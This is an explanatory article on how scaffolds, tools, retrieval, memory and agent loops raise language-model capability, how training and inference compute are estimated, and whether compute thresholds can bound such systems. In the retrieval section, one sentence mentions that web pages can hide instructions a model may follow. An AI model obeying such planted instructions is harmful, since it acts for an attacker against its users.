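# Capability from scaffolds, tools and agent orchestration, and whether compute limits can bound it

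## What a scaffold is and how compute is counted

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a fairly short program that uses them to process text. A model usually has many billions of weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. Given some text, the program computes a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. A bare model does nothing else, so it cannot open a file, search the web or carry anything over from one conversation to the next.

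Commercial AI products do all of this because developers wrap the model in other software. This software, called the scaffold, writes the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, keeps its state and decides when to call it again. Many papers from 2026 call it a "harness". An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it take repeated actions towards a goal. The most familiar agents are coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can search a company's code, change it and test the result.

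Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, while adding a scaffold takes almost none. Several laws use training compute, the total number of operations used to produce a model's weights, as their trigger. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. Whether such a rule can work, or a stricter one that limited compute outright, depends on whether limiting compute also limits what the finished system can do.

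### The four parts of a deployed system

The line between a "model" and a "system" is not settled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, assign the weights and source code to the model, and everything beyond them, such as calls to other models and outside services, to the system. The system's share needs dividing further, because its pieces cost very different amounts and different people control them. That gives four parts: weights, scaffold, external tools and inference budget.

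A model's weights stay the same once training ends. The scaffold is ordinary code and text, and anyone with access to the model can write one, including customers the developer doesn't know. External tools are the programs and services that the scaffold can reach, such as a command line, a search engine, a database or a chemistry package. Tools add abilities without changing the weights. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers unreliably gets them right once it can call a calculator.

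The inference budget is how much an operator allows the model to run on each task, where inference means running a trained model rather than training it. The operator can set a maximum number of calls or tokens, a time limit, or a number of parallel attempts from which to pick the best. Of the parts an operator can add after training, this is the only one that directly adds to the compute the model itself uses.

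*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the system differently, into a model and a harness with six jobs. The harness turns raw signals such as terminal output into something the model can use, chooses what goes into each prompt, runs the loop, carries out actions, stores the state, and checks or restrains the whole process. Tool access and budget control therefore both belong to the harness. This grouping suits an engineer, who has to build all of it, but it obscures the difference between having a loop and deciding how many times it may run, and the compute used depends on that decision.

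### One task through a minimal agent

A working scaffold can be very small. The core of mini-swe-agent, described on the SWE-bench team's *Nano SWE Agent* page, is about 100 lines of Python. The agent's only tool is bash, a standard command line for running programs and handling files. The same team, at Princeton and Stanford, built SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can fix real bugs from public software projects.

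Suppose the task is a bug report saying that a function in some library crashes when a user passes it an empty list. The scaffold starts a list of messages with the text of the report and its standing instructions, which are to reply with one shell command and to signal in a set way when the work is finished. It sends the list to the model. The model replies with text, perhaps a guess at where the fault lies and then a command to search the source folder for the function's name. Guo and colleagues note that "a proposal is not an executed action", and at this point the command has not been run and no file has been touched.

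The scaffold now picks the command out of the reply. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a programmer's reading of the code, points out that it does this by plain text parsing, without the special tool-calling formats that many models support. The scaffold runs the command, and the shell prints a file name and a line number. The scaffold then adds the model's reply and the shell's output to the end of the list and sends the whole list to the model again. The model has kept nothing from the first call, so the list is its only record of what it has done. The second reply might open the file, the third edit the faulty line, and the fourth run the library's tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the list, and the model can respond to it in the next reply. The loop stops when the model gives the finishing signal or the budget runs out.

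Gemini 3 Pro, running in this loop, solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of those bugs. SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard where every model runs in the same minimal loop, so that differences in score reflect the weights rather than the scaffold. Its main leaderboard is open to any design, including systems that retrieve documents first or make several attempts and review them.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run of this kind round by round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a larger scaffold called OpenHands, worked on a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The agent planned in the first of its 31 rounds. By the tenth, it had read a test file and written a script to reproduce the bug. It was running tests in the twenty-third and wrote up its fix in the last. Across all 500 tasks, this model spent about two thirds of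 its rounds exploring the code and making the fix, and most of the rest setting up and testing.

The same study found that token use and success were only loosely related. It ran eight models four times on every task. On average, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose a little from the lowest-token run to the next and then levelled off. In the high-token runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. But these differences arose by chance under one fixed setup, so they are weak evidence about what happens when an operator deliberately raises the budget and plans how to use the extra tokens.

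### Scaffolding and post-training

Further training can also make a model better at such work. Post-training covers everything a developer does to the weights after pretraining, the long initial training run on a large body of text. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

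In principle, post-training can be distinguished from scaffolding by comparing the model's weights before and after. If the weights have changed, someone has trained the model. If they are identical and the system behaves differently, the cause is the scaffold, the tools or the budget. For example, instructing a model to work through a problem step by step is scaffolding, while training it on thousands of worked solutions until it does so unprompted is post-training, even if a user could not tell the results apart.

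Behaviour can also move from the scaffold into the model's weights. Guo and colleagues describe developers training models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, where earlier agents relied on the scaffold for these behaviours. Developers can use records of an agent's runs for that training, so a good scaffold may affect the next version of the model.

The distinction affects the count because post-training uses training compute and a scaffold does not. People disagree about how much post-training compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the pretraining run, partly because outside developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model and nobody could keep re-measuring it. They estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Those estimates are a poor guide to current models because they date from 2024, before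 developers began using far more compute for reinforcement learning. A recital in the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Under either approach, adding a scaffold after release does not raise the total.

### Estimating the operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on decimal numbers. Two short formulas cover most of what follows:

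training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The 2 is there because, for each token, a model multiplies each weight by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, sets out this count. Training needs this calculation, called the forward pass, and then a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every weight to make the prediction slightly better. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, so the total is 2 + 4 = 6 per weight for each token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used the same figure in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and researchers still use it, as in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models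 improve with scale.

Compute is counted using "active" parameters because many large models use only part of their weights to process each token. Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, one of the eight models in the coding study, has 480 billion parameters and uses about 35 billion of them for each token. The active count determines how much compute the model takes to run, and for models of this type it belongs in the training formula too.

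Both formulas leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The compute this step needs for each token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they worked mainly with texts of 1,024 tokens, but agents process far longer ones. In their fuller formula, attention increases forward compute by a fraction, which is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it). A width of 10,000 is plausible for a model with 10¹¹ parameters. For a model of that width, the fraction reaches one at 120,000 tokens, so each token takes twice the compute that the short formula gives. Many newer designs need less compute for attention than this.

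### What one run costs, and what a million cost

For example, a model with 10¹¹ (100 billion) parameters, all active, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have been trained on about 17 trillion tokens, according to the first formula. According to the second, a long task of ten million tokens would use 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one five-millionth of the training compute.

Heim and Koessler give the peak speed of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, as 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would finish the task in under two hours and the training run in about a thousand years.

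Agents can reach ten million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels, by rereading the same text. The scaffold sends the whole list of messages each time, so an agent that adds 2,000 tokens a round has a history of 200,000 tokens after 100 rounds, but the model has processed 2,000 + 4,000 + 6,000 + ... + 200,000 tokens, or about ten million in all. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the total. Bai and colleagues found that agentic coding used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, mostly because of this rereading. Among their 500 tasks, the one that used the most tokens averaged about seven million more than the one that used the fewest, so ten million is high but not extraordinary.

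However, token counts can overstate the arithmetic, because providers often store the results of processing a stretch of text and reuse them when it recurs, which is called caching. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper, says that caching cuts the price but leaves the number of tokens processed unchanged. That is true of the billed token count but misleading about FLOP, since the discount applies where the provider has skipped most of the work. In the example, only 200,000 tokens are new, so perfect reuse reduces the compute about fiftyfold, to 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP before attention. The figure of 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP fits an agent that gets no benefit from caching, or one that writes ten million new tokens. Correcting for caching lowers the estimate and correcting for attention raises it, but neither brings a single run anywhere near the compute used in training.

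One user's compute is negligible next to the training run's, but if a million people each start one such task a day, together they use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and match the training run in five days. Training takes six operations per active parameter per token and inference takes two, so whatever the model's size, the two totals are equal once users have processed three times as many tokens as the developer trained on, in this case about 50 trillion.

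Real providers work at this scale. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said Google's model APIs, the interfaces outside software uses to call its models, handled about 22 billion tokens a minute in July. By October the figure was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The October rate comes to about 46 trillion tokens a day, more than four times the imagined fleet's total. If all of that traffic went to the model in the example, it would reach the crossing point in little over a day. But Google spreads the traffic over several models, Pichai called the cheaper Flash series its "workhorse", and some of the tokens are presumably cached history.

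The training run in the example is also small by current standards. Developers seldom publish their totals, so outsiders estimate them, sometimes from little evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its *models over 1e25 flop* but marks the figure "speculative". The largest run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models have probably passed it. The ten-million-token task uses one 250-millionth of the compute of a run the size of Grok 4's, and the million daily users would need 250 days to use as much as that run.

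## Measuring a gain that needs no retraining

Adding a scaffold barely changes the compute total, but it can greatly change what the system can do. Test scores are an awkward measure of that change. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a general-knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress, and neither can be compared with a legal limit written in FLOP. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique. Their survey covers fine-tuning as well as prompts, tools and scaffolds, so some of its entries change the weights.

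### From test scores to training compute

The calculation starts with a model trained with compute C, which scores p on some test. Someone then adds the technique to a model with the same training compute and measures the new score, p*. The next step is to estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would also score p*. The gain is the ratio of the two:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

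A gain of 5 therefore means that the technique helped as much as training with five times the compute. The definition assumes that developers always choose the best balance of model size and data for their training compute.

C′ is the hard part to measure, because doing so properly would mean training a series of larger models. Davidson and colleagues mostly searched published results for cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments themselves. In these cases the larger model had not reached p*, so dividing its training compute by the smaller model's gives a lower bound on the gain.

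Toolformer, a typical case, is a model of about six billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. The underlying model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates, so the gain on those tests is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than about 20. The fine-tuning took around 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used in the original training.

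The same model with the same tools did less well on other tests. On question answering, a comparison with OPT, a model from Meta, gave a gain of at least 7. On translation, Toolformer did not improve significantly even though it could call a translator, so the gain was 1. GPT-3 and OPT differ from Toolformer in design and training data, which may account for some of the apparent gain.

### What each technique costs

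Davidson and colleagues estimated two costs for each technique. One is the compute needed once, usually for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training. The other is the compute needed for every answer, as a multiple of what the model used before. These are their figures, in order of inference cost:

| Technique | What it does | Gain | One-time cost | Inference multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
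| Toolformer | Fine-tunes a model to use five tools | >20 on facts, maths and dates | ~0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT | Fine-tunes a model to use a web browser | >13 on question answering | ~0.01% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Fine-tunes on instructions and human ratings | >3,900 at following instructions; none on many other tests | ~0.31% | 1 |
| Self-made data | Fine-tunes on coding puzzles that a model wrote and solved | >22 on coding | ~0.04% | 1 |
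| Teacher model | Fine-tunes a small model on a larger one's explanations | ~10 on a range of tests | ~2.5% | 1 |
| Data cleaning | Fine-tunes on carefully prepared science papers | ~5 on science; >67 on maths | ~10% | 1 |
| Process feedback | Trains a checker to judge each step of a solution | ~8 on maths | ~0.001% | 1 |
| Memory retrieval | Looks up similar text while writing | >43 on one text-prediction set; lower on others | <3.3% | <1.1 |
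| AlphaCode selection | Chooses among thousands of candidate programs | ~6 on coding | ~0.45% | <2 |
| Few-shot prompting | Puts solved examples in the prompt | >26 on one set of tests; lower on others | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | Prompts the model to reason step by step | >9 on many tests | 0 | ~10 |
| Data cleaning with majority voting | Also takes the commonest of many answers | >6 on science; >2,000 on maths | ~10% | >16 on science; >64 on maths |
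| LATS agent | Searches through a tree of possible actions | >10 on coding | 0 | ~80 |
| Tree of thoughts | Searches through a tree of reasoning steps | No estimate | 0 | ~100 |
| Verification | Has a checker pick the best of 100 solutions | >26 on maths | ~0.05% | 200 |

The techniques fall into three groups by how much extra inference they need. Toolformer, WebGPT and the others at the top need little or none. Few-shot prompting and chain of thought need a moderate amount. Chain of thought uses around ten times as much inference as answering directly, because the written reasoning can be ten times as long as the answer. LATS, tree of thoughts and verification use around a hundred times as much as answering directly, because they generate and compare many attempts.

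As of 2023, every technique in this survey that added little or no inference compute changed the model's weights, and those that left the weights alone multiplied inference compute by at least five, where an estimate exists. For a single user, even the eightyfold increase with LATS is tiny compared with training compute, but a provider that ran it for every customer would need eighty times the hardware.

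Some of the 1s in the last column are too low. A model that browses the web has to read the pages it opens, and processing those tokens takes compute. Process feedback has a multiple of 1 only because it is compared with ordinary verification, which already generates many candidate solutions.

### Where the measure breaks down

The chain-of-thought figure is a good test of the method because Davidson and colleagues estimated it twice. Their first estimate used Google's PaLM models. On two sets of maths problems, chain of thought improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did, which gives a gain of about 9. But Google had trained the larger model on too little data for its size. A better-trained version would have scored higher, making the gain from chain of thought look smaller.

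The second estimate used Anthropic models that probably had less of this problem. On seven of eight tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, the calculation gave 0.05, which would mean that reasoning step by step was equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. That number is meaningless, because it arose from the larger model scoring lower than the smaller one without chain of thought. The new tests were also less mathematical, so the fall from 9 isn't all due to better-trained models, but 9 is still a badly misleading figure for the general value of chain of thought.

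The LATS figure is also fragile, because it depends on which GPT-4 score is used. The lower bound of 10 comes from GPT-3.5 with LATS beating GPT-4 without it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, when GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times the compute to train. (OpenAI has not published either total.) *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, 2024) reports that LATS raised GPT-3.5 from 48% to 87%, while four papers put plain GPT-4 at 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. If GPT-4 scores 87%, the two are tied and the lower bound no longer holds. After checking with the LATS team, Lifland, Becker and Campos also corrected the inference cost from 80 times to about 168.

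A very large gain can also mean that extra training does little for the task. If scores on a test barely rise with model size, C′ becomes very large, and so does the ratio. One curve that Davidson and colleagues fitted to a maths benchmark implied a 1.2 million-fold gain from data cleaning and majority voting, and they doubted that the curve described the real relationship. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well, and to compare it with a larger model when the comparison favours it.

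For many agents the ratio can't be calculated. A bare model cannot search a file system or run a chemistry robot, however much compute goes into training it, so there is no C′. The same can happen on tasks that need only reasoning. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained "student" models to do without a scaffold what a "teacher" model did with one. Students the same size as the teacher still performed worse than it did, while larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The researchers also proved, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems that models cannot solve if they reason only briefly before answering.

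These problems cast more doubt on the size of the gains than on their existence. Davidson and colleagues had low confidence in each estimate, but thought the estimates together showed that cheap techniques could improve performance on particular tasks as much as 10 to 100 times more pretraining compute would. That was a fair reading in 2023, but it is a poor guide to what the same techniques add now, because the models tested were mostly GPT-3, PaLM and their contemporaries, and developers have since trained models to reason step by step and use tools.

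### The estimate for reasoning models

Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are the main example of that change. Their developers use reinforcement learning to train them to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) puts the compute-equivalent gain at about 10, with individual estimates between 1 and 100. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* still used the figure of 10 in August 2026, alongside an estimate that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute.

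Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score and divided it by the pretraining compute of GPT-4o, the model on which o1 was probably based. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in pretraining compute.

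The estimate of how much training compute a gain is equivalent to depends heavily on which models are used to draw the curve relating compute to score. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind reported that the score on GPQA Diamond rose 29 points, from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1 at its highest setting. According to Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy*, which compares models from many developers, each tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP adds about 12 points on this test. At that rate, a 29-point gain would take about 260 times the training compute, whereas a curve based on other models gives a figure of 9 times.

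Part of the gain also comes from extra inference. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. It attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to longer thinking, which multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20. But even with extended thinking switched off, the newer model produced two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so the half credited to training includes some gain from extra inference.

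The gain was at least broader than most of those in the 2023 survey. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, including one in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found a one-off jump with reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Developers were increasing both inference and reinforcement learning over the same months, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

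### Adding gains together

Real agents use several techniques at once. If the gains multiplied, a tool worth 20 times the training compute and a prompt worth 9 times would together be worth 180 times, and a handful of techniques would be worth more compute than anyone has. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as techniques are combined, but had too little data to check.

The evidence on training methods is better. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with various improvements to the training recipe, separately and together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. They also found that a gain can depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was about 8 times as efficient as an older design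 at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. The study did not test scaffolds, but it shows that a single number for a technique's gain may hold at only one scale.

The one comparison involving agents points the other way. Lifland and colleagues looked at HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with actions, had a gain of about 4, and LATS had a gain of about 400. Together their gain was about 1,850, slightly more than the 1,600 expected from multiplying the two. All of these figures rest on a line through two data points, so they are weak evidence.

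Lifland and colleagues nevertheless needed a rule for combining gains, because they wanted to forecast how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people found better ways to use it. They did this work for SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks. They adjusted the published gains to an imagined average task, mostly downwards, and combined them within five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and data. Then they sorted the five totals from largest to smallest and multiplied them, with each one counting for less than the one before:

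total gain = G₁ × G₂^M × G₃^(M²) × G₄^(M³) × G₅^(M⁴)

M represents how well the categories combine. When M is 1, the gains multiply in full, and when it is 0, only the largest gain counts. They chose 0.6, partly by intuition, which made the total grow by about one order of magnitude a year. Other values they considered defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, gave rates from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude a year.

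The total is even more sensitive to M. Their category figures for late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, from which the formula gives about 1,200 with M at 0.3, 45,000 at 0.6 and 2.4 million at 0.8. Even the middle value looks too high, because Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for such techniques to raise GPT-2 to GPT-4's level in competitive programming, a gap they put at less than 10,000. Their trend also includes rising inference costs, since newer agents make many more calls to the model. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously, and it shouldn't be used to set a limit.

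*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast AI algorithms in general are becoming more efficient, all around three- or fourfold a year. A tenfold yearly gain from post-training techniques alone would be surprising by comparison, although the estimates don't measure quite the same thing. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) also pointed out that the compute used for reasoning training could not keep growing tenfold every few months, because it would soon reach the size of the largest training runs.

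Lifland and colleagues came to think that the compute-equivalent gain had "serious flaws" and recommended tracking test scores directly. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did something close to this with thousands of open-weight models (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026). For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. They fitted this boundary to older models and checked it against newer ones. The boundary hardly moved on four of six benchmarks, but it kept rising on difficult maths problems.

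If post-training were adding an order of magnitude a year across the board, newer models should have exceeded the old boundary on all six. They did not, which is fairly strong evidence against a general trend as steep as the forecast's, at least for techniques that change the weights. It is much weaker evidence about scaffolds, because Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same standard tests and did not look for the best agent someone could build around each.

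## Prompts, tools, retrieval and memory around a single model

A finished model's weights are fixed, so a scaffold can improve the system only by changing the model's input and what happens to its output. This helps for three main reasons. Ordinary code can do exact work, such as arithmetic, that a model does unreliably. The scaffold can supply information that the weights lack. It can also return the result of each action to the model so the model can correct its mistakes.

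Suppose a company asks an agent which of its 4,000 invoices were paid twice. The model's weights contain nothing about these invoices, so the scaffold has to provide them. If the scaffold puts all 4,000 into the prompt, the model may miss some matches, but it can instead write a short program that compares every pair. If the program crashes because some suppliers write the date differently, the scaffold can add the error message to the prompt so that the model can fix the program and run it again.

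Better wording of the request would not have been enough because, as Guo and colleagues note, prompting alone cannot supply missing knowledge or keep track of a changing situation. Choosing the right documents supplies the knowledge, but the system still needs the agent's loop to detect when a step has gone wrong.

### Instructions, examples and plans

Nearly every scaffold places standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, before the user's request. They describe the agent's job, the format of its replies and the rules it should follow. A developer can add worked examples, such as two invoices that count as duplicates and two that look alike but are for separate monthly payments. The model processes the instructions and examples as ordinary text, and its replies tend to follow them.

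Instructions fail when the model misses them, which is more likely in a long prompt. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026), a set of notes from a meeting of software developers, points out that a model that can accept a very long text won't necessarily focus on the right parts. One developer at the meeting keeps the agent's instruction file under 200 lines. Long instructions also add to the text that the model processes again in every round.

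A plan is text that the model writes for its own later use. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, built a modular coding agent called NanoHarness to test components such as planning separately. Its planning tool stores a to-do list of up to ten items, with no more than one marked as in progress. The scaffold checks the list's format, puts the current version back into the prompt and adds a reminder if the model hasn't updated it for several rounds. This keeps the remaining steps in view during a long task. But the scaffold can't check whether the plan is any good, so a correctly formatted plan passes even if the model has misunderstood the task.

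### Tool calls and code execution

To offer the model a tool, the scaffold puts the tool's name, purpose and required inputs into the prompt. The model replies with a request in a fixed format, for example to read lines 40 to 80 of a file. The scaffold checks the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the list of messages.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for coding. The number of tools ranged from one in mini-swe-agent to 43 in Claude Code, which withholds some tool descriptions until the model needs them. Eight of the agents support MCP, a common standard for connecting outside tools, so users can add tools the developer never planned for.

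NanoHarness has four file tools, which read a file, write one, edit one, and find files by name. An agent with a shell can do all of this, but separate tools are harder to misuse. To change a line through the shell, the model has to write a command in which one misplaced quotation mark can damage the file. A typical editing tool takes the old text and the new text, and returns an error if the old text isn't in the file. A reading tool can also limit how much of a large file enters the prompt.

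Tool calls in a fixed format also let the model do more in each round. Hu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SWE-bench Pro, another set of bug-fixing tasks. With mini-swe-agent, it made about 60 calls in 62 rounds. With OpenCode, a larger agent that accepts several calls at once, it made about 70 calls in 32 rounds. It therefore reread its history less often and processed 1.2 million prompt tokens per task instead of 1.9 million. Qwen3.7-Max also made more calls per round with OpenCode, but its token use doubled because each prompt was longer.

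Code execution is the most general tool. The model writes a program, and the scaffold runs it in an isolated environment called a sandbox and adds the output or error message to the prompt. In the invoice example, the program can read all 4,000 invoices and print only the duplicates, so the prompt never has to contain the invoices. Codex also lets the model write code that calls its other tools, which can keep intermediate results out of the prompt.

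The computer runs the program exactly as written, but the model may have written the wrong program. For example, a program that looks for duplicate payments by comparing only suppliers, dates and amounts will flag two separate purchases of the same item on the same day. If a program crashes, the model can work from the error message, but a plausible wrong answer gives no sign that anything is wrong. Coding agents therefore rely on tests, which turn some wrong answers into visible failures. An agent that writes its own tests can still miss whatever it didn't think of when it wrote the code.

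### Finding documents

An agent often needs information from a collection too large to fit in the prompt. Retrieval takes a query, searches the collection and adds the best matches to the prompt.

One common retrieval method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The scaffold computes an embedding for each passage in advance. When a query arrives, the scaffold computes its embedding and returns the passages with the most similar ones. A search for "money back" can then find a passage about refunds that doesn't contain those words. Plain text search would miss it because it looks for exact words or patterns.

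In about four million lines of source code, Barbaste and colleagues found no agent that used embeddings to search code. The agents use text search, file-name patterns and parsers that recognise program structure. A likely reason is that a function usually has the same name wherever it appears, so an exact search finds nearly every use of it. Text search also searches the current files, while stored embeddings go out of date whenever the agent edits something.

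An agent can search repeatedly and use each result to choose the next query, which makes up for some weak searches, but it has less protection against a bad document. *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, a 2026 guide for programmers, notes that models lack their users' context. A model may therefore fail to detect that a page describes an old version of the company's software. Web pages also add a security risk, because someone can hide instructions in them that the model may follow.

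### Compressing the history

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Since the scaffold keeps adding messages, a long task can exceed the limit. Context compression, also called compaction, replaces part of the history with something shorter.

NanoHarness reduces the prompt in stages. It saves very long tool outputs to files and leaves only each file's location and a short preview in the prompt. If the history still grows too long, it shortens older messages while keeping the most recent 20. As a last resort, it has a model summarize the history so far. The agent can then continue beyond the context limit, and each later round takes less compute because the model has less text to process.

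The scaffold has to discard material before anyone knows what later steps will need. An early message might contain a requirement that a program print dates without leading zeros, which may not matter until 80 rounds later. If the scaffold saved the message to a file, the agent can reread it, but only if something prompts the model to look.

### Memory files and skills

A memory file carries information from one session to the next. During or after a task, the agent writes down facts it may need again, such as where the invoices are and which supplier writes dates with the month before the day. The scaffold adds these notes, or the ones that seem relevant, to the prompt in later sessions. Codex has a system for keeping such notes, while mini-swe-agent keeps only the history of the current task.

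To a user, an agent with a memory file seems to learn from experience, although its weights never change and it uses no training compute. Anyone with the file can give the same experience to another copy of the agent. But a wrong note will mislead the agent in every session until someone corrects it, and a lesson from one project may be bad advice in another.

Skills are written procedures for particular kinds of work. The scaffold puts only the name and a short description of each skill into the prompt, and adds the full text when the model requests it. Nine of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied use the same file format for skills. NanoHarness has six skills, including one for diagnosing failed builds and one for testing a program with unusual inputs. Because each entry is short, an agent can have many skills without making the prompt much longer. However, a skill only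 helps if the model loads it, and the model has to choose which skills to load from one-line descriptions.

### Adding the components one at a time

Hu and colleagues tested these components on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent has to recreate an existing program from scratch. The agent can run the original to see how it behaves, and tests then check its version. They started with mini-swe-agent and added one component at a time, using two open-weight models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agents had no network access, so none of the gains came from looking things up online.

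The experiment also included subagents, which are separate runs of a model that take on part of the work. Task-specific subagents studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with the new version's and reviewed the result before submission. General subagents handled ordinary software development stages, such as designing the software and writing tests.

| Added to mini-swe-agent | Qwen score (points) | DeepSeek score (points) | Qwen prompt tokens | DeepSeek prompt tokens |
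|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Planning | small gain | small gain | +21% | +4% |
| Skills | small gain | larger gain than Qwen's | +13% | +3% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% | +52% |
| Everything together | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

With everything added, Qwen's score rose from 42.88 to 50.25 and DeepSeek's from 45.14 to 51.35. Claude Code, a full commercial product, scored only about two points higher with Qwen and one and a half points higher with DeepSeek.

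The gains required little extra inference, unlike those from prompting and search in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues. The full set of components increased Qwen's prompt tokens by 16% and its output tokens by 38%, which added about 670,000 tokens per task. For the model with 10¹¹ parameters in the earlier example, that is about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP before caching, or one 75-millionth of its training compute. But the starting agent already used a lot of inference, processing about four million prompt tokens per task with Qwen and ten million with DeepSeek.

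The extra tokens mattered less than how the agents used them. Hu and colleagues found that the basic agent often ran the original program too many or too few times. When recreating jq, a tool for processing data files, it ran 133 small trials of the original without covering the main functions, and its version passed 25% of the tests. NanoHarness ran 43 trials and passed 68%. On calcurse, a calendar program, the basic agent began writing after only three trials and passed 62%, while NanoHarness ran 45 and passed 75%. Hu and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so the cases show how the components can help but not how much they usually do.

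Context compression lowered both scores, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the loss of requirements and debugging details. Summarising was probably not the main cause, because the average prompt without compression was about 38,000 tokens for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek, far below the researchers' 350,000-token budget. The earlier stages of compression, such as replacing long outputs with previews, more likely caused the drop, and a gentler version might have done less harm. The agents also finished much sooner with compression, after 62 rounds instead of 104 for Qwen and 54 instead of 142 for DeepSeek, so they may have stopped before the work was done.

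The combined result does not show how much a single agent gained, because the researchers never tested all the other components together without subagents. The clearest single-agent result is for the file tools, which on their own provided more than half of the combined improvement. The separate gains also overlap. For Qwen, the gains from the file tools and task-specific subagents add up to 10.48 points, but the full set, which included two components that lowered the score on their own, gained only 7.37.

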